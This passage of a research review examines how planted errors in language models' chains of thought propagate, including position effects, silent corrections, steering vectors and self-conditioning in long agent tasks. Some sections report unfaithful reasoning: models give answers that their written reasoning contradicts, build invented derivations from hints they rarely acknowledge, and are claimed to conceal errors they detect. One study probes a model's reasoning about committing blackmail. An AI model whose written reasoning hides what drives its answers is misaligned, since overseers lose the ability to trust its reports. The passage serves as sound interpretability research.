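School arithmetic was both the easiest test and the only one with numerical changes, so its low propagation rate might only mean that numerical changes are easy to ignore. To find out, Jia and Mu planted statements asserting a wrong number in school arithmetic problems, and altered numbers and operators in harder tasks, including the multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows the propagation rates for Gemma.

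| Change | School arithmetic | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| In words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Numerical changes propagated about 16 times as often in multistep arithmetic as in school arithmetic. In school arithmetic, changes in words did only slightly more harm than numerical ones, so the low rate comes mainly from the task, not the type of change.

In multistep arithmetic, however, numerical changes propagated much more often than changes in words. A wrong number goes straight into the next line of the calculation, whereas a false remark about the answer leaves the numbers intact. In two other tasks, evaluating true-or-false expressions and counting objects, numerical changes propagated slightly less often than changes in words.

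Jia and Mu summarize the comparison by saying that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of explained deviance. Deviance measures how badly a statistical model fits the data. For each continuation, take the probability that the statistical model gave to what actually happened, then add up the logarithms of these probabilities and multiply by −2. A better fit gives a lower total. Starting from a model that gives every continuation the same chance of error propagation, adding the kind of change lowered the deviance by 29.4. Adding four levels of difficulty lowered it by another 3,567.0, and allowing the two factors to interact lowered it by 13.8. The share for difficulty is

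3,567.0 / (29.4 + 3,567.0 + 13.8) ≈ 0.988

This is a share of what the three terms explain together, which is only about 11% of the total deviance. The published rates imply that errors propagated in about a quarter of the 28,584 continuations in this analysis, which gives a starting deviance of roughly 31,800, and the three terms remove about 3,600 of it. Other factors, including chance, therefore account for most of the variation in whether an error propagates.

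The choice of difficulty levels also raises the share attributed to difficulty. Multistep arithmetic is the only task in the top level, which contains only numerical changes, so the gap of 46 percentage points between numerical changes and changes in words on this task counts towards difficulty. When multistep arithmetic was grouped with the other hard tasks, difficulty's share was 97.1%. In a version that added difficulty before the kind of change, the shares were 96.7% for difficulty and 2.9% for the kind of change. Difficulty clearly explains more than the kind of change in this data, but the 98.8% share does not show that numerical changes propagated more than three times as often as changes in words on the same hard task.

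### Small models and disputed labels

All three models have between seven and nine billion parameters. Jia and Mu also measure difficulty by the model's own accuracy, so they can't distinguish a task that is hard in itself from one that the model is just bad at. Llama's higher rates fit the idea that a model starts to depend on its written steps near the limit of its ability. If so, a much stronger model would show the same pattern on much harder tasks, but this experiment can't confirm that.

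The two human annotators rejected 14 of the 35 automatic propagation labels they checked in one sample from the hard reasoning tasks. In those cases the model had answered correctly, but the scoring software had usually mistaken a stray letter "A" for its choice. In a random sample of 60 continuations, the annotators put the propagation rate at 24% for hard reasoning (the automatic labels gave 44%), 15% for knowledge questions and zero for school arithmetic. The three tests are in the same order as in the main results, but the real difference between knowledge questions and hard reasoning is probably smaller. The multistep arithmetic figure should be more reliable, because the software compares whole numbers there.

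The experiment also lacks a harmless change for comparison. A model's answer to a hard question may be so unstable that almost any change would alter it. Jia and Mu checked whether continuations reused words that appeared only in the planted step. In school arithmetic, 37.6% of these words reappeared when the error propagated and 27.4% when the model silently corrected it. In hard reasoning, the figures were only 1.7% and 0.8%. Reuse was higher when the error propagated, as expected, but some failures on hard questions may be due to general instability rather than acceptance of the false step.

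### Early and late errors

Earlier changes did more harm in this experiment, as they did in von Recum and colleagues' work. When Jia and Mu changed a step a quarter of the way through, errors propagated in 33.5% of cases, compared with 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three quarters.

Early errors propagate more often partly because more steps remain to build on them. The propagation rate was 19.7% when one or two steps remained and 41.0% when nine or more did. Among chains with three or four steps left, the rates for early, middle and late errors were 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, so the rate no longer fell steadily with position. Hard reasoning tasks account for most of the high rate for late errors.

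Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, make a stronger claim about the first step. They used problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. They took the summary a model writes after solving a problem correctly, removed the sentences that directly gave the answer, and planted the rest at the start of a new chain of thought. In one version, they also changed any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. They then added the word "Alternatively" and had the model continue from there. With the wrong value, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B.

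These losses are large, but the planted text was a nearly complete solution with a wrong result, not an ordinary first step. The test placed this text only at the start, so it doesn't show whether the same text would do less damage later.

Liao and colleagues also stopped R1-Distill-Qwen-7B after its own first step and asked for an answer. When that answer was wrong, the accuracy of the full reasoning was 40% lower on average. No one planted an error here, so the weak first step and the wrong final answer may both come from a gap in the model's ability.

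In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion. They changed a number or an operator in correct GSM8K solutions and had Qwen2.5-7B continue from the error.

| Steps in the solution | Changed step | Type of change | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Number | 14.64 |
| 4 | 3 | Number | 29.56 |
| 4 | 4 | Number | 51.69 |
| 2 | 2 | Operator | 43.97 |
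| 3 | 2 | Operator | 17.91 |
| 3 | 3 | Operator | 56.78 |

They call this "late-stage fragility" and suggest that a model becomes committed to its line of reasoning as it goes on. But the operator changes suggest a simpler explanation. Changing the second step caused a 44-point drop when it was the last step and an 18-point drop when another step followed. The step was equally far from the start in both cases, so the difference was probably due to whether it came last.

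The last step of a school arithmetic problem normally contains the answer, so an error there gives the model a wrong answer directly. In one example, a baker has 90 cookies left and bakes 30 more, and the altered last step gives the total as 115 instead of 120. The model only has to report that total. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) makes a related point about AI systems that complete a task through a series of tool calls. An error in the last call can't spread because nothing comes after it, so tests with short chains underestimate how much errors spread. The latest point at which Jia and Mu changed a step was three quarters of the way through, when the model usually still had work to do.

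One real conflict remains. In four-step solutions, changing the third step caused twice as large a loss as changing the second, although neither step should contain the final answer. That result is doubtful because the same paper's appendix gives losses of 59.92, 60.47 and 61.70 points for numerical changes at steps two, three and four. If those figures are right, the position of a wrong number hardly mattered.

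Zhang and colleagues used their finding to design ASCoT, a method that checks late steps more strictly than early ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% when it gave every step equal weight. The gain could arise because late errors are especially harmful, or because the method mainly benefits from rechecking the final answer.

### How a stated answer creates a position effect

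In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Gabriel Garcia directly tested the role of the stated answer. Many GSM8K solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia changed the steps in the first, middle or last third of complete solutions, then gave them to Qwen2.5-3B and asked for the answer. The model scored 97% with intact solutions, 98% when the first third was wrong, 97% when the middle third was wrong, and 21% when the last third was wrong.

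The large loss from errors in the last third depends mostly on the answer line. When Garcia removed that line and left the rest of the reasoning in place, the loss fell from 76 points to 4. The largest loss, 6.3 points, then came from errors in the middle third.

Another test combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong answer lines. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer.

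| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The answer line mattered far more than the reasoning, although sound reasoning partly protected the models when the line was wrong. Both the content and the position of the line mattered. Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong answer in 59% of cases when it came at the end of the solution, but in only 2% when it came in a header before the question.

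The pattern reversed with 60 artificial problems whose solutions had no answer line. The early steps of these solutions extracted the quantities that all the later steps used. Phi-3-mini scored 80% with intact solutions, 70% when the last third was wrong and 3% when the first third was wrong. The same procedure can therefore make either the start or the end of a solution look decisive, depending on where the essential information is.

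Models use their reasoning while they write it. When Garcia stopped Qwen2.5-3B after its first step, the model could give fewer than 4% of the answers it later got right. The tendency to copy appears when the model reads a finished solution, even one of its own. It followed a wrong answer line in 69% of cases when the line came after its own reasoning, and in 63% when the line came after reasoning from elsewhere.

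### The effect of model size

Larger models were much less likely to copy a wrong answer line. On the same 100 questions, the rate for Qwen2.5 fell from 59% with 7 billion parameters to 6% with 14 billion and 1% with 32 billion. The largest model could answer 30 of these questions without any reasoning, but it also rarely copied the wrong line on the other 70, so it must have used the sound reasoning it was given.

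The rate also varied between models of similar size. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, followed the wrong line in 30% of cases. On a reworded version of the test, Qwen3-8B did so in 73% of cases and Qwen3-14B in 48%. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did so in 98%, despite being trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

Instruction training does not seem to cause the copying. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong line in 90% of cases, compared with 59% for the version trained to follow instructions.

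Reasoning before answering may help models resist planted errors. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B answered all 100 questions correctly whichever third of the solution contained errors, even with the answer line present. This is hard to reconcile with how often it followed a wrong line after sound reasoning, unless thinking was off in those tests.

Larger models were also less affected by the wrong intermediate calculations in *Fragile Thoughts*, where the planted text stated no final answer. Larger models are therefore presumably better at redoing calculations in general, not only at ignoring answer lines.

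### Controls for experiments on position

Garcia proposes three checks for any study that alters a chain of thought to find out which steps matter:

- Ask the question without the reasoning. If the model does equally well, its resistance to wrong steps shows only that it didn't need them.
- Record where each solution states its answer.
- Change early, middle and late steps separately, and report all the results.

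The experimenter should then repeat the test without the answer line, choosing the replacement sentence carefully because it can also affect the model's answer. When the replacement was a remark about verifying the computation, Phi-3-mini put a minus sign in front of its answer in 58 of 100 cases. With a more neutral sentence, it scored 90%.

The same concern applies to models that judge other models' work. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* includes solutions that keep the correct answer but omit the last quarter of the reasoning. A judge that rejects such a solution must be using the reasoning, since the answer is correct.

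None of the studies that disagree about position fully meets these standards. Zhang and colleagues did not separate the last step from the answer it contains, and Liao and colleagues planted a wrong result only at the start. Both found their largest losses where the planted text supplied a finished result, as Garcia's account predicts. The decline that Jia and Mu found is harder to explain with that account, because they made the same kinds of change at all three positions. But some of those changes state an answer outright, and the published figures for each position combine all the kinds. Separate figures for the changes that don't state an answer would show whether early errors are more harmful in themselves.

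## Corrections that the written reasoning does not show

A reasoning model can finish its chain of thought with a wrong result and then give the right answer. Phan and colleagues studied these silent corrections in Qwen3-4B and in R1-8B, R1-14B and R1-32B, three models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. For each question in two mathematics tests, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a chain of thought and stopped right after a wrong calculation. The tested model continued from there. A small model then checked the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer separately against the correct result.

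### A wrong conclusion and a right answer

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. With the false sum 3 + 4 = 6 planted, R1-32B's reasoning subtracted 6 from 16 and concluded with $20. Its final answer reworked the problem with 3 + 4 = 7, which left nine eggs to sell, and gave $18 without mentioning that the reasoning had reached a different figure.

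On GSM8K, the R1 models silently corrected the error in 55 to 78% of cases and corrected it in their written reasoning in fewer than 6%. On the harder MATH500 problems, they silently corrected 41 to 59%. Qwen3-4B corrected far more errors openly, 42.7% on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH500. It silently corrected 20.1% on GSM8K and fewer on MATH500, where the published figures conflict (10.8% and 5.8%).

The R1 models may have corrected so little in their reasoning because they check little of their work on easy problems. When no error is planted, R1-32B reasons through the duck problem in four short paragraphs and does not recheck any calculation.

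### Remembering the answer or solving the problem again

A model could give the right answer despite wrong reasoning because it remembers the answer from its training data or solves the problem again when it writes the answer. Phan and colleagues tested both explanations by changing the set-up. The table shows the percentage of silent corrections on GSM8K.

| Model | Original test | New numbers and names | Question hidden | Answer tied to reasoning | Reasoning cut off at the error |
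|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 55 | 69 | 41 | 32 | 67 |
| R1-14B | 77 | 71 | 62 | 55 | 78 |
| R1-32B | 74 | 72 | 67 | 63 | 80 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 49 | 12 | 12 | 81 |

The control for memorized answers works well. GPT-5 rewrote each problem with new details, so that Janet's eggs became oranges that Carlos sells for a total of $16. Remembering the original answer of $18 doesn't help with the new problem, yet the models still made silent corrections at high rates.

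The controls meant to rule out the model solving the problem again are much weaker. When Phan and colleagues hid the question, they removed only one of two copies of the numbers, because the faulty reasoning still included the 16 eggs Janet collects, the 3 she eats and the 4 she uses for muffins. In the published example, the answer adds 3 and 4 again. In another version, the answer had to begin with "Based on my thinking above". This lowered the correction rate for every model, but in the published example the model still redid the sum. When the reasoning stopped right at the error, it contained no conclusion to report, so the model had to work out the result in its answer, and it usually did.

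Phan and colleagues conclude that the models don't bypass their reasoning. The hidden-question results show that the models read the reasoning, but the models could have taken the numbers from it and redone the arithmetic. That seems the simplest explanation of the $18.

A more direct test is to stop the model from writing anything between its reasoning and its answer. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) did this with a different planted premise, an unsupported statement at the end of a finished chain of thought that a wrong option was the answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1-32B chose that option in 17% of cases when it could explain its answer first and in 40% when it had to answer at once. For the 7-billion-parameter R1 model, the figures were 23% and 77%. These models evidently do much of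 their correcting while they write the explanation. QwQ-32B, by contrast, chose the planted option slightly less often when it had to answer at once (12% against 17%).

### Larger errors and silent corrections

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) recorded silent correction after a planted error in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B, before Phan and colleagues described it as a new finding. Yee and Li's team also varied the size of the error. They took the models' own correct solutions to word problems, added either 1 or 101 to a number that the answer depended on, and sorted the continuations by hand.

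All three models recovered more often from the larger error, so the less plausible number had less influence. Their written reasoning did not always show this. GPT-4 pointed out large errors more often than small ones and made fewer silent corrections. But most of Llama-3's extra recoveries were silent, and Claude 3 Opus commented slightly less often on the large errors even though it recovered from more of them. Counting the objections in Claude's reasoning would therefore suggest that the larger error was slightly more convincing.

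GPT-4 also recovered more often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice. These changes affected open corrections more than silent ones. Yee and colleagues infer that the two kinds of correction have different mechanisms. But a single error-detection process could produce the same results if the model's tendency to comment on errors varied.

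### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues looked for a trace of silent correction in the models' internal activity. At each layer of the network, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers used them as follows:

1. They ran 1,000 GSM8K training questions twice. One run had correct reasoning and a correct answer, and the other had a planted error, wrong reasoning and a correct answer.
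2. For each run, they averaged the activations at a chosen layer over all the tokens of the final answer, which gave one list of numbers, h.
3. They subtracted the ordinary run's list from the planted run's list and averaged the differences over the n questions:

v = (1/n) × Σ (h_planted − h_ordinary)

The result, v, is the critique vector. To steer a model with it, the researchers add a multiple of v to the activations while the model works on another task:

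h′ = h + αv

A positive coefficient α should strengthen whatever v represents, and a negative one should weaken it. When Phan and colleagues compared v with each model's vocabulary, the closest words were "Wait", "however" and "but" for R1-32B, and "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B.

Steering changed how well the models found errors in worked solutions. In one solution, Gerald earns $30 a day for "an entire week", but the solution counts only five days. R1-32B accepted this without steering but flagged the error with α = 1, because a week has seven days. On ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong paragraph or report that there is none, α = 1 raised error detection by about 5%. Overall accuracy, which also covers correct solutions, rose by 1.8 to 2.5 points with α = 1 and fell by 1.5 to 4.2 points with α = −1. The effect was larger on planted errors, where positive steering raised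 Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77% to nearly 90% and negative steering lowered it to just above 50%. Steering instead with the model's representation of the word "wrong" had small and inconsistent effects.

The vector clearly affects error detection, but it may not represent the hidden detection of an error. The activations come from the final answer, where the model is already contradicting its reasoning by writing "3 + 4 = 7". The vector could therefore represent contradicting earlier text, which would also fit words such as "but" and "however".

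Phan and colleagues tried to rule out faulty reasoning as the only reason the activations differ. They trained a classifier to separate the two kinds of run and applied it to runs in which the error had reached the answer. It labelled 64 to 68% of these as corrected, which they compare with the 50% expected from guessing. But a classifier that detected only corrections should have labelled almost none of them as corrected, so it probably responds partly to the faulty reasoning. A second classifier, trained only on runs with planted errors, separated corrected from uncorrected runs well. Like the first, it used activations from the final answers, whose content differs between corrected and uncorrected runs, so it may have relied on that difference.

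### The models' own errors

Silent correction nearly disappeared when the errors were the models' own. Phan and colleagues ran the same models on the unaltered GSM8K questions:

| Model | Reasoning wrong | Reasoning wrong, answer right | Share of wrong reasoning corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 17.5% | 1.9% | 11% |
| R1-14B | 7.3% | 0.5% | 7% |
| R1-32B | 5.5% | 0.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1% | 0.2% | 5% |

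The 1.9% that Phan and colleagues call a recovery rate is a share of all questions, most of which the model reasoned about correctly. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the fairer comparison. R1-8B silently corrected about 11% of its own wrong reasoning, compared with 55 to 59% after a planted error. The rates on MATH500 were between zero and 9%. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a separate search for silent corrections in unedited reasoning, which found none except on questions the model had probably seen in training.

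The most likely reason is that a model's own error comes from something it misunderstands or doesn't know. R1-32B can add 3 and 4, so it corrects the planted sum when it redoes the addition. A model that takes "an entire week" to mean five days will probably do so again when it writes its answer. Tsui found that models caught few of their own errors even when those errors appeared in a user's message, which supports this explanation, because moving an error does not supply the missing knowledge. The questions also differ, since a planted error can fall on any question, while a model's own errors fall mostly on questions that are hard for it, where wrong steps propagate more anyway.

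A planted error is also less probable under the model's own predictions than an error the model makes itself. For example, the model would have given "6" a very low probability after "3 + 4 =". The internal surprise signal that G. and Lindsey found should therefore be stronger after a planted error, and it might prompt the model to check. They also found that assistant models settle on a topic before the first word of a reply and become less certain when a prefilled opening departs from it. But they did not measure whether this uncertainty leads to correction. The difference in certainty between a model's own text and other models' text was also close to zero in models of about two billion parameters and grew with size, so surprise may matter little in the smallest reasoning models.

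Researchers could separate the two explanations by taking a question the model usually solves and planting an error the model made in another attempt at it. Such an error would be typical of the model, but one it is able to correct. None of these experiments planted errors of this kind.

Sentences that a model would not have written may also have less influence in general. In *Thought Branches* (2025), researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or considering consequences into a model's reasoning about whether to commit blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or contexts had small, inconsistent effects. When the researchers instead resampled the model's reasoning until it produced such a sentence itself, its behaviour changed substantially. Experiments with planted steps may therefore understate how much a model's own steps matter.

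### Internal signs of a model's own errors

A model's activations might still contain information about errors that the model does not correct. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether its reasoning would end in a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the classifier scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.79 after the first step alone, while a classifier given only the words of that step scored 0.59. The model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 on average when its reasoning was wrong, only slightly below the 4.87 when it was correct.

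Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors and conceal them, but the activations may mostly reflect how hard the question is for the model. If they showed which attempts were wrong, the best-scoring of several attempts at a question should usually be right. Picking the best-scoring of 12 attempts gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62%, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote. For the 7-billion-parameter version, this method did no better than a random pick. Difficulty does not explain everything, because wrong attempts scored worse than correct attempts at the same question in most of the non-reasoning models tested. The one reasoning model showed no such difference, but only 14 questions were available for the comparison.

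Steering away from the "error" direction improved accuracy by at most 4 points, and the same setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points. The critique vector had similarly small effects on the models' own errors. Across four unaltered mathematics tests, it left R1-8B's accuracy unchanged. The largest gain, 6.6 points for Qwen3-4B, amounts to two of 30 competition questions. Phan and colleagues suggest that harder problems involve missing knowledge, which extra checking cannot supply.

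### Rejecting a step and still changing the answer

Models can also show the opposite mismatch, rejecting a planted step in words but changing their answer. Xiong and colleagues inserted false restatements of the answer options into the reasoning of six models. Some restatements shifted the labels by one place, and others altered the content of an option. A model that objects to the restatement should keep its conclusion, while one that accepts it should change its conclusion accordingly. Conclusions matched the written reaction in only 46 to 58% of cases on GPQA, depending on the model, and in 49 to 68% on simpler factual questions. They matched more often when the model objected.

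One factual question asks for the median international income in 2020. Without the inserted text, QwQ-32B chose option C, $10,000. The inserted text changed option B from $1,000 to $1,500 and called this a "reliable external correction". The model wrote in its reasoning that the user had already provided the options, which amounts to rejecting the correction, but it then chose B.

This example does not prove that the model secretly believed the correction. Its original reasoning had considered whether the question was a trick, so it was largely guessing, and almost any insertion might have changed its answer. Merely discussing option B could have made the model reconsider it. Xiong and colleagues had no harmless insertion for comparison, so they can't separate these possibilities from a hidden effect of the false claim.

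Expressed doubt can also mislead in the other direction. When Phan and colleagues added "Wait" to the reasoning about Janet's eggs, R1-32B wrote that something didn't seem right. It rechecked the calculation, again using six eggs, and confirmed $20, but then gave the correct answer, $18.

### Steps that do not affect the answer

Many steps in a chain of thought have little influence even when they are correct. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured each step's effect on the probability P that a model gives to its eventual answer. They stop the reasoning after the step, prompt for the answer at once and record P. They then repeat this with slightly altered numbers in the step, in the steps before it, or in both. The score averages the effect of the step in the two contexts:

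score = ½ × (|P(context intact, step intact) − P(context intact, step altered)| + |P(context altered, step intact) − P(context altered, step altered)|)

In an invented example, altering a step lowers P from 0.98 to 0.96 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.40)/2 = 0.21. The step is almost redundant when the earlier steps are intact, but the model can use it when they are not.

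On the MATH test, more than 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its work. In one test, a model wrote a correct check after numbers the researchers had altered, but still gave the wrong answer.

The score probably underestimates early steps. If a model cannot yet predict the answer, P is close to zero whether or not the step is intact, even if later steps build on that step. Zhao and colleagues did find higher scores for later steps. But their pruning test partly supports the measure. One model kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its steps was removed, but lost accuracy quickly when the highest-scoring steps were removed.

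Zhao and colleagues also made a steering vector by subtracting the average activations of low-scoring steps from those of high-scoring ones. Adding it to a wrong step that a Qwen model had ignored made the model's answer wrong in about half of cases, whereas a random vector of the same size did so in at most 4%. Subtracting it from a wrong step that had misled the model often restored the right answer, but random vectors sometimes worked nearly as well there. A model can therefore either use or ignore a false step without any change in the step's wording.

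### Inferring a premise's influence from the text

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that when a model corrects an error without saying so, its answer is right but its written reasoning can be wrong. Someone who read only R1-32B's reasoning about the ducks would conclude that the planted sum had determined the answer. Someone who also read the answer would see that the two conflict, but not why the model changed its figure.

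A premise can also determine an answer without the model acknowledging it. The same work describes a model given a hint that the answer to a problem was 4. The model wrote a derivation with an invented cosine of 0.8, and analysis of its internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only about 39%.

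The best evidence in the text that a planted premise affected the answer is a result that few other mistakes would produce. For example, if the final answer gives Janet's income as $20, the planted sum is the obvious explanation. A rejection of the premise, an expression of doubt or a calculation that repeats it is weaker evidence about its effect, since each can occur whether or not the premise affects the answer.

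## Errors in long chains of reasoning

The experiments so far mostly plant a single false premise, but in a long task a model has many chances to make an error of its own. In the simplest account of such a task, each of n steps goes wrong with probability e, the model finds and repairs each error with probability d, the steps are independent, and one unrepaired error spoils the result. The chance of a correct result is then

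(1 − e(1 − d))^n

If a model makes an error in one step out of a hundred and catches none of them, it gets a 100-step task right 37% of the time. If it catches nine errors in ten, it gets a 100-step task right 90% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the version without detection to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls to s. If each step succeeds with probability p, that length is

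H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. A gain that looks negligible on a short test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long with the same success rate.

The value of d is hard to estimate, since models repair far fewer of their own errors than of planted ones.

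### Which errors survive checking

A single value of d also doesn't show how detection varies with the size of an error. When GPT-6 Luna checked medical physics worksheets, it caught 64% of errors below 5% and 93% of those above 20%. If small and large errors were equally common, 36 of every 100 small ones and 7 of every 100 large ones would be missed, so 84% of the remaining errors would be small. Running the same check again would leave at best 13 small errors and fewer than one large one, in which case 96% of the remaining errors would be small. The second check would probably miss many of the same errors as the first.

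With one error per hundred steps and these detection rates, a 100-step task would succeed 81% of the time. Catching every large error would raise this only to 84%, whereas catching small errors as often as large ones would raise it to 93%. The calculation assumes that any undetected error makes the task fail, which is more realistic for exact arithmetic than for rough estimates.

### Histories with planted errors

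Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn, they gave the model one word, and it had to add that word's number to a running total and report the new total. If the total was 57 and "brain" stood for −45, the answer was 12. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

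Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. This measure counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total is wrong, so an earlier error in the total can't account for the decline.

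The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell with each increase in the share of errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after an error-free history, so length alone no longer hurt them. But their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

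Models tend to continue a text in the way it began, so past mistakes make new ones more likely. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They varied how many errors the history contained, but not how implausible the errors were.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) examines whether a model's initial confidence protects it from earlier errors by comparing its accuracy on spatial reasoning problems with and without two wrong answers earlier in the conversation. If planted errors overturned only answers the model was unsure of, the problems it found easiest should stay the easiest. They mostly did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between accuracy with and without the errors. For GPT-4.1 the correlation was only 0.13, so its accuracy without the errors hardly predicted its accuracy with them.

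Reasoning removed self-conditioning in the running-total task. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in their history were wrong as when they were correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for success instead of a likely continuation, and the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works through each turn afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

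The second reason would not apply within a single chain of thought, where a wrong step stays in the context until the end. Gemma 3 models that wrote ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with the earlier steps left in the history, still made more mistakes after planted errors. Their training also differed, so the comparison can't show which of the two reasons matters.

Telling models to recheck the running total at every turn worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text made the model reach its input limit sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking. Showing a model only the most recent turns helped, but this works only when the latest total contains all the information required for the next step.

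Reasoning models can still execute very long lists of steps in a single turn. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5 would have left an unrepaired error about once in 9,750 steps.

### The same steps inside a longer task

A step can also become harder because the task around it is longer, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, had Qwen3-8B calculate a sequence in which each value depends on the last:

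x_k = a_k × x_(k−1) + b_k

The prompt listed the numbers a and b for every step. Each of 100 tasks of 24 steps was identical to the first half of a task of 48 steps, and the model attempted every task eight times. It got the first 24 values right in 697 of 800 runs of the short tasks, but in 573 of 800 runs of the long ones.

In a second experiment, Zhao looked at steps 19 to 24 in runs with no earlier errors. The failure rate was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Self-conditioning can't explain this difference, since all earlier values were correct. The longer lists in the prompt seem to be the main cause for Qwen3-8B, although they added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, which Zhao tested at 48 and 96 steps, the longer lists explained about half of a 31.5-point loss.

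The model also made errors at a higher rate in the second half of a run. If the error rate were constant, the chance of getting 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting 24 right. In the first experiment, the actual chance was about 50 percentage points lower. When Zhao restarted the model from the correct 24th value and set the remaining steps as a new task, the failure rate returned to that of a short task.

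These results bear on a debate about AI agents, models that act through tools over many turns. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent's chance of failure might stay constant for each minute the task would take a human. Later analyses, including Ord's own, found that the failure rate appeared to fall as tasks got longer. Zhao proves that the success curves behind these analyses can't establish that the rate falls, because the curves mix easy and hard tasks.

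Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% failure rate per step and half have 10%. The average rate is 5.5% at the first step. After 20 steps, most of the tasks with the 10% rate have failed, and the average among the remaining tasks is about 2.2%, although the rate never changed within any task.

### Errors in an agent's history

An agent's history includes its failed actions and the resulting error messages. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, inserted such failures into unfinished runs of ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They left the household's state and the number of remaining actions unchanged, and compared the failures with neutral turns of the same length. The table shows by how many percentage points each insertion lowered the success rate.

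| Turns inserted | Failures, a quarter of the way | Neutral turns, a quarter of the way | Failures, halfway | Neutral turns, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 5.9 |

Failures always did more harm than neutral text, by 1.9 to 3.8 points. This difference did not clearly grow with the number of failures, so most of the extra harm from a second and third failure seems to come from the added length.

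The inserted turns were honest about having failed. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when a history is false. They saved 319 moments at which an agent filling in a plan had entered a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The new model saw one of four histories:

| History | Next entries correct |
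|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| With a neutral note | 51% |
| With a note that named the error and gave the correct value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The correct value was visible in both of the last two cases, but rewriting the history did more harm than making no edit. An error-free history had helped in the running-total task, where the history itself held the total. Here, the wrong value was still in the plan, and the rewritten history hid it.

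Apart from the difference in truth, the note came in a user's message and implied that work remained, unlike the rewritten action. Either difference could have helped, but most of the gain came from the correct value. In a further test, a note that only flagged the error had no clear effect.

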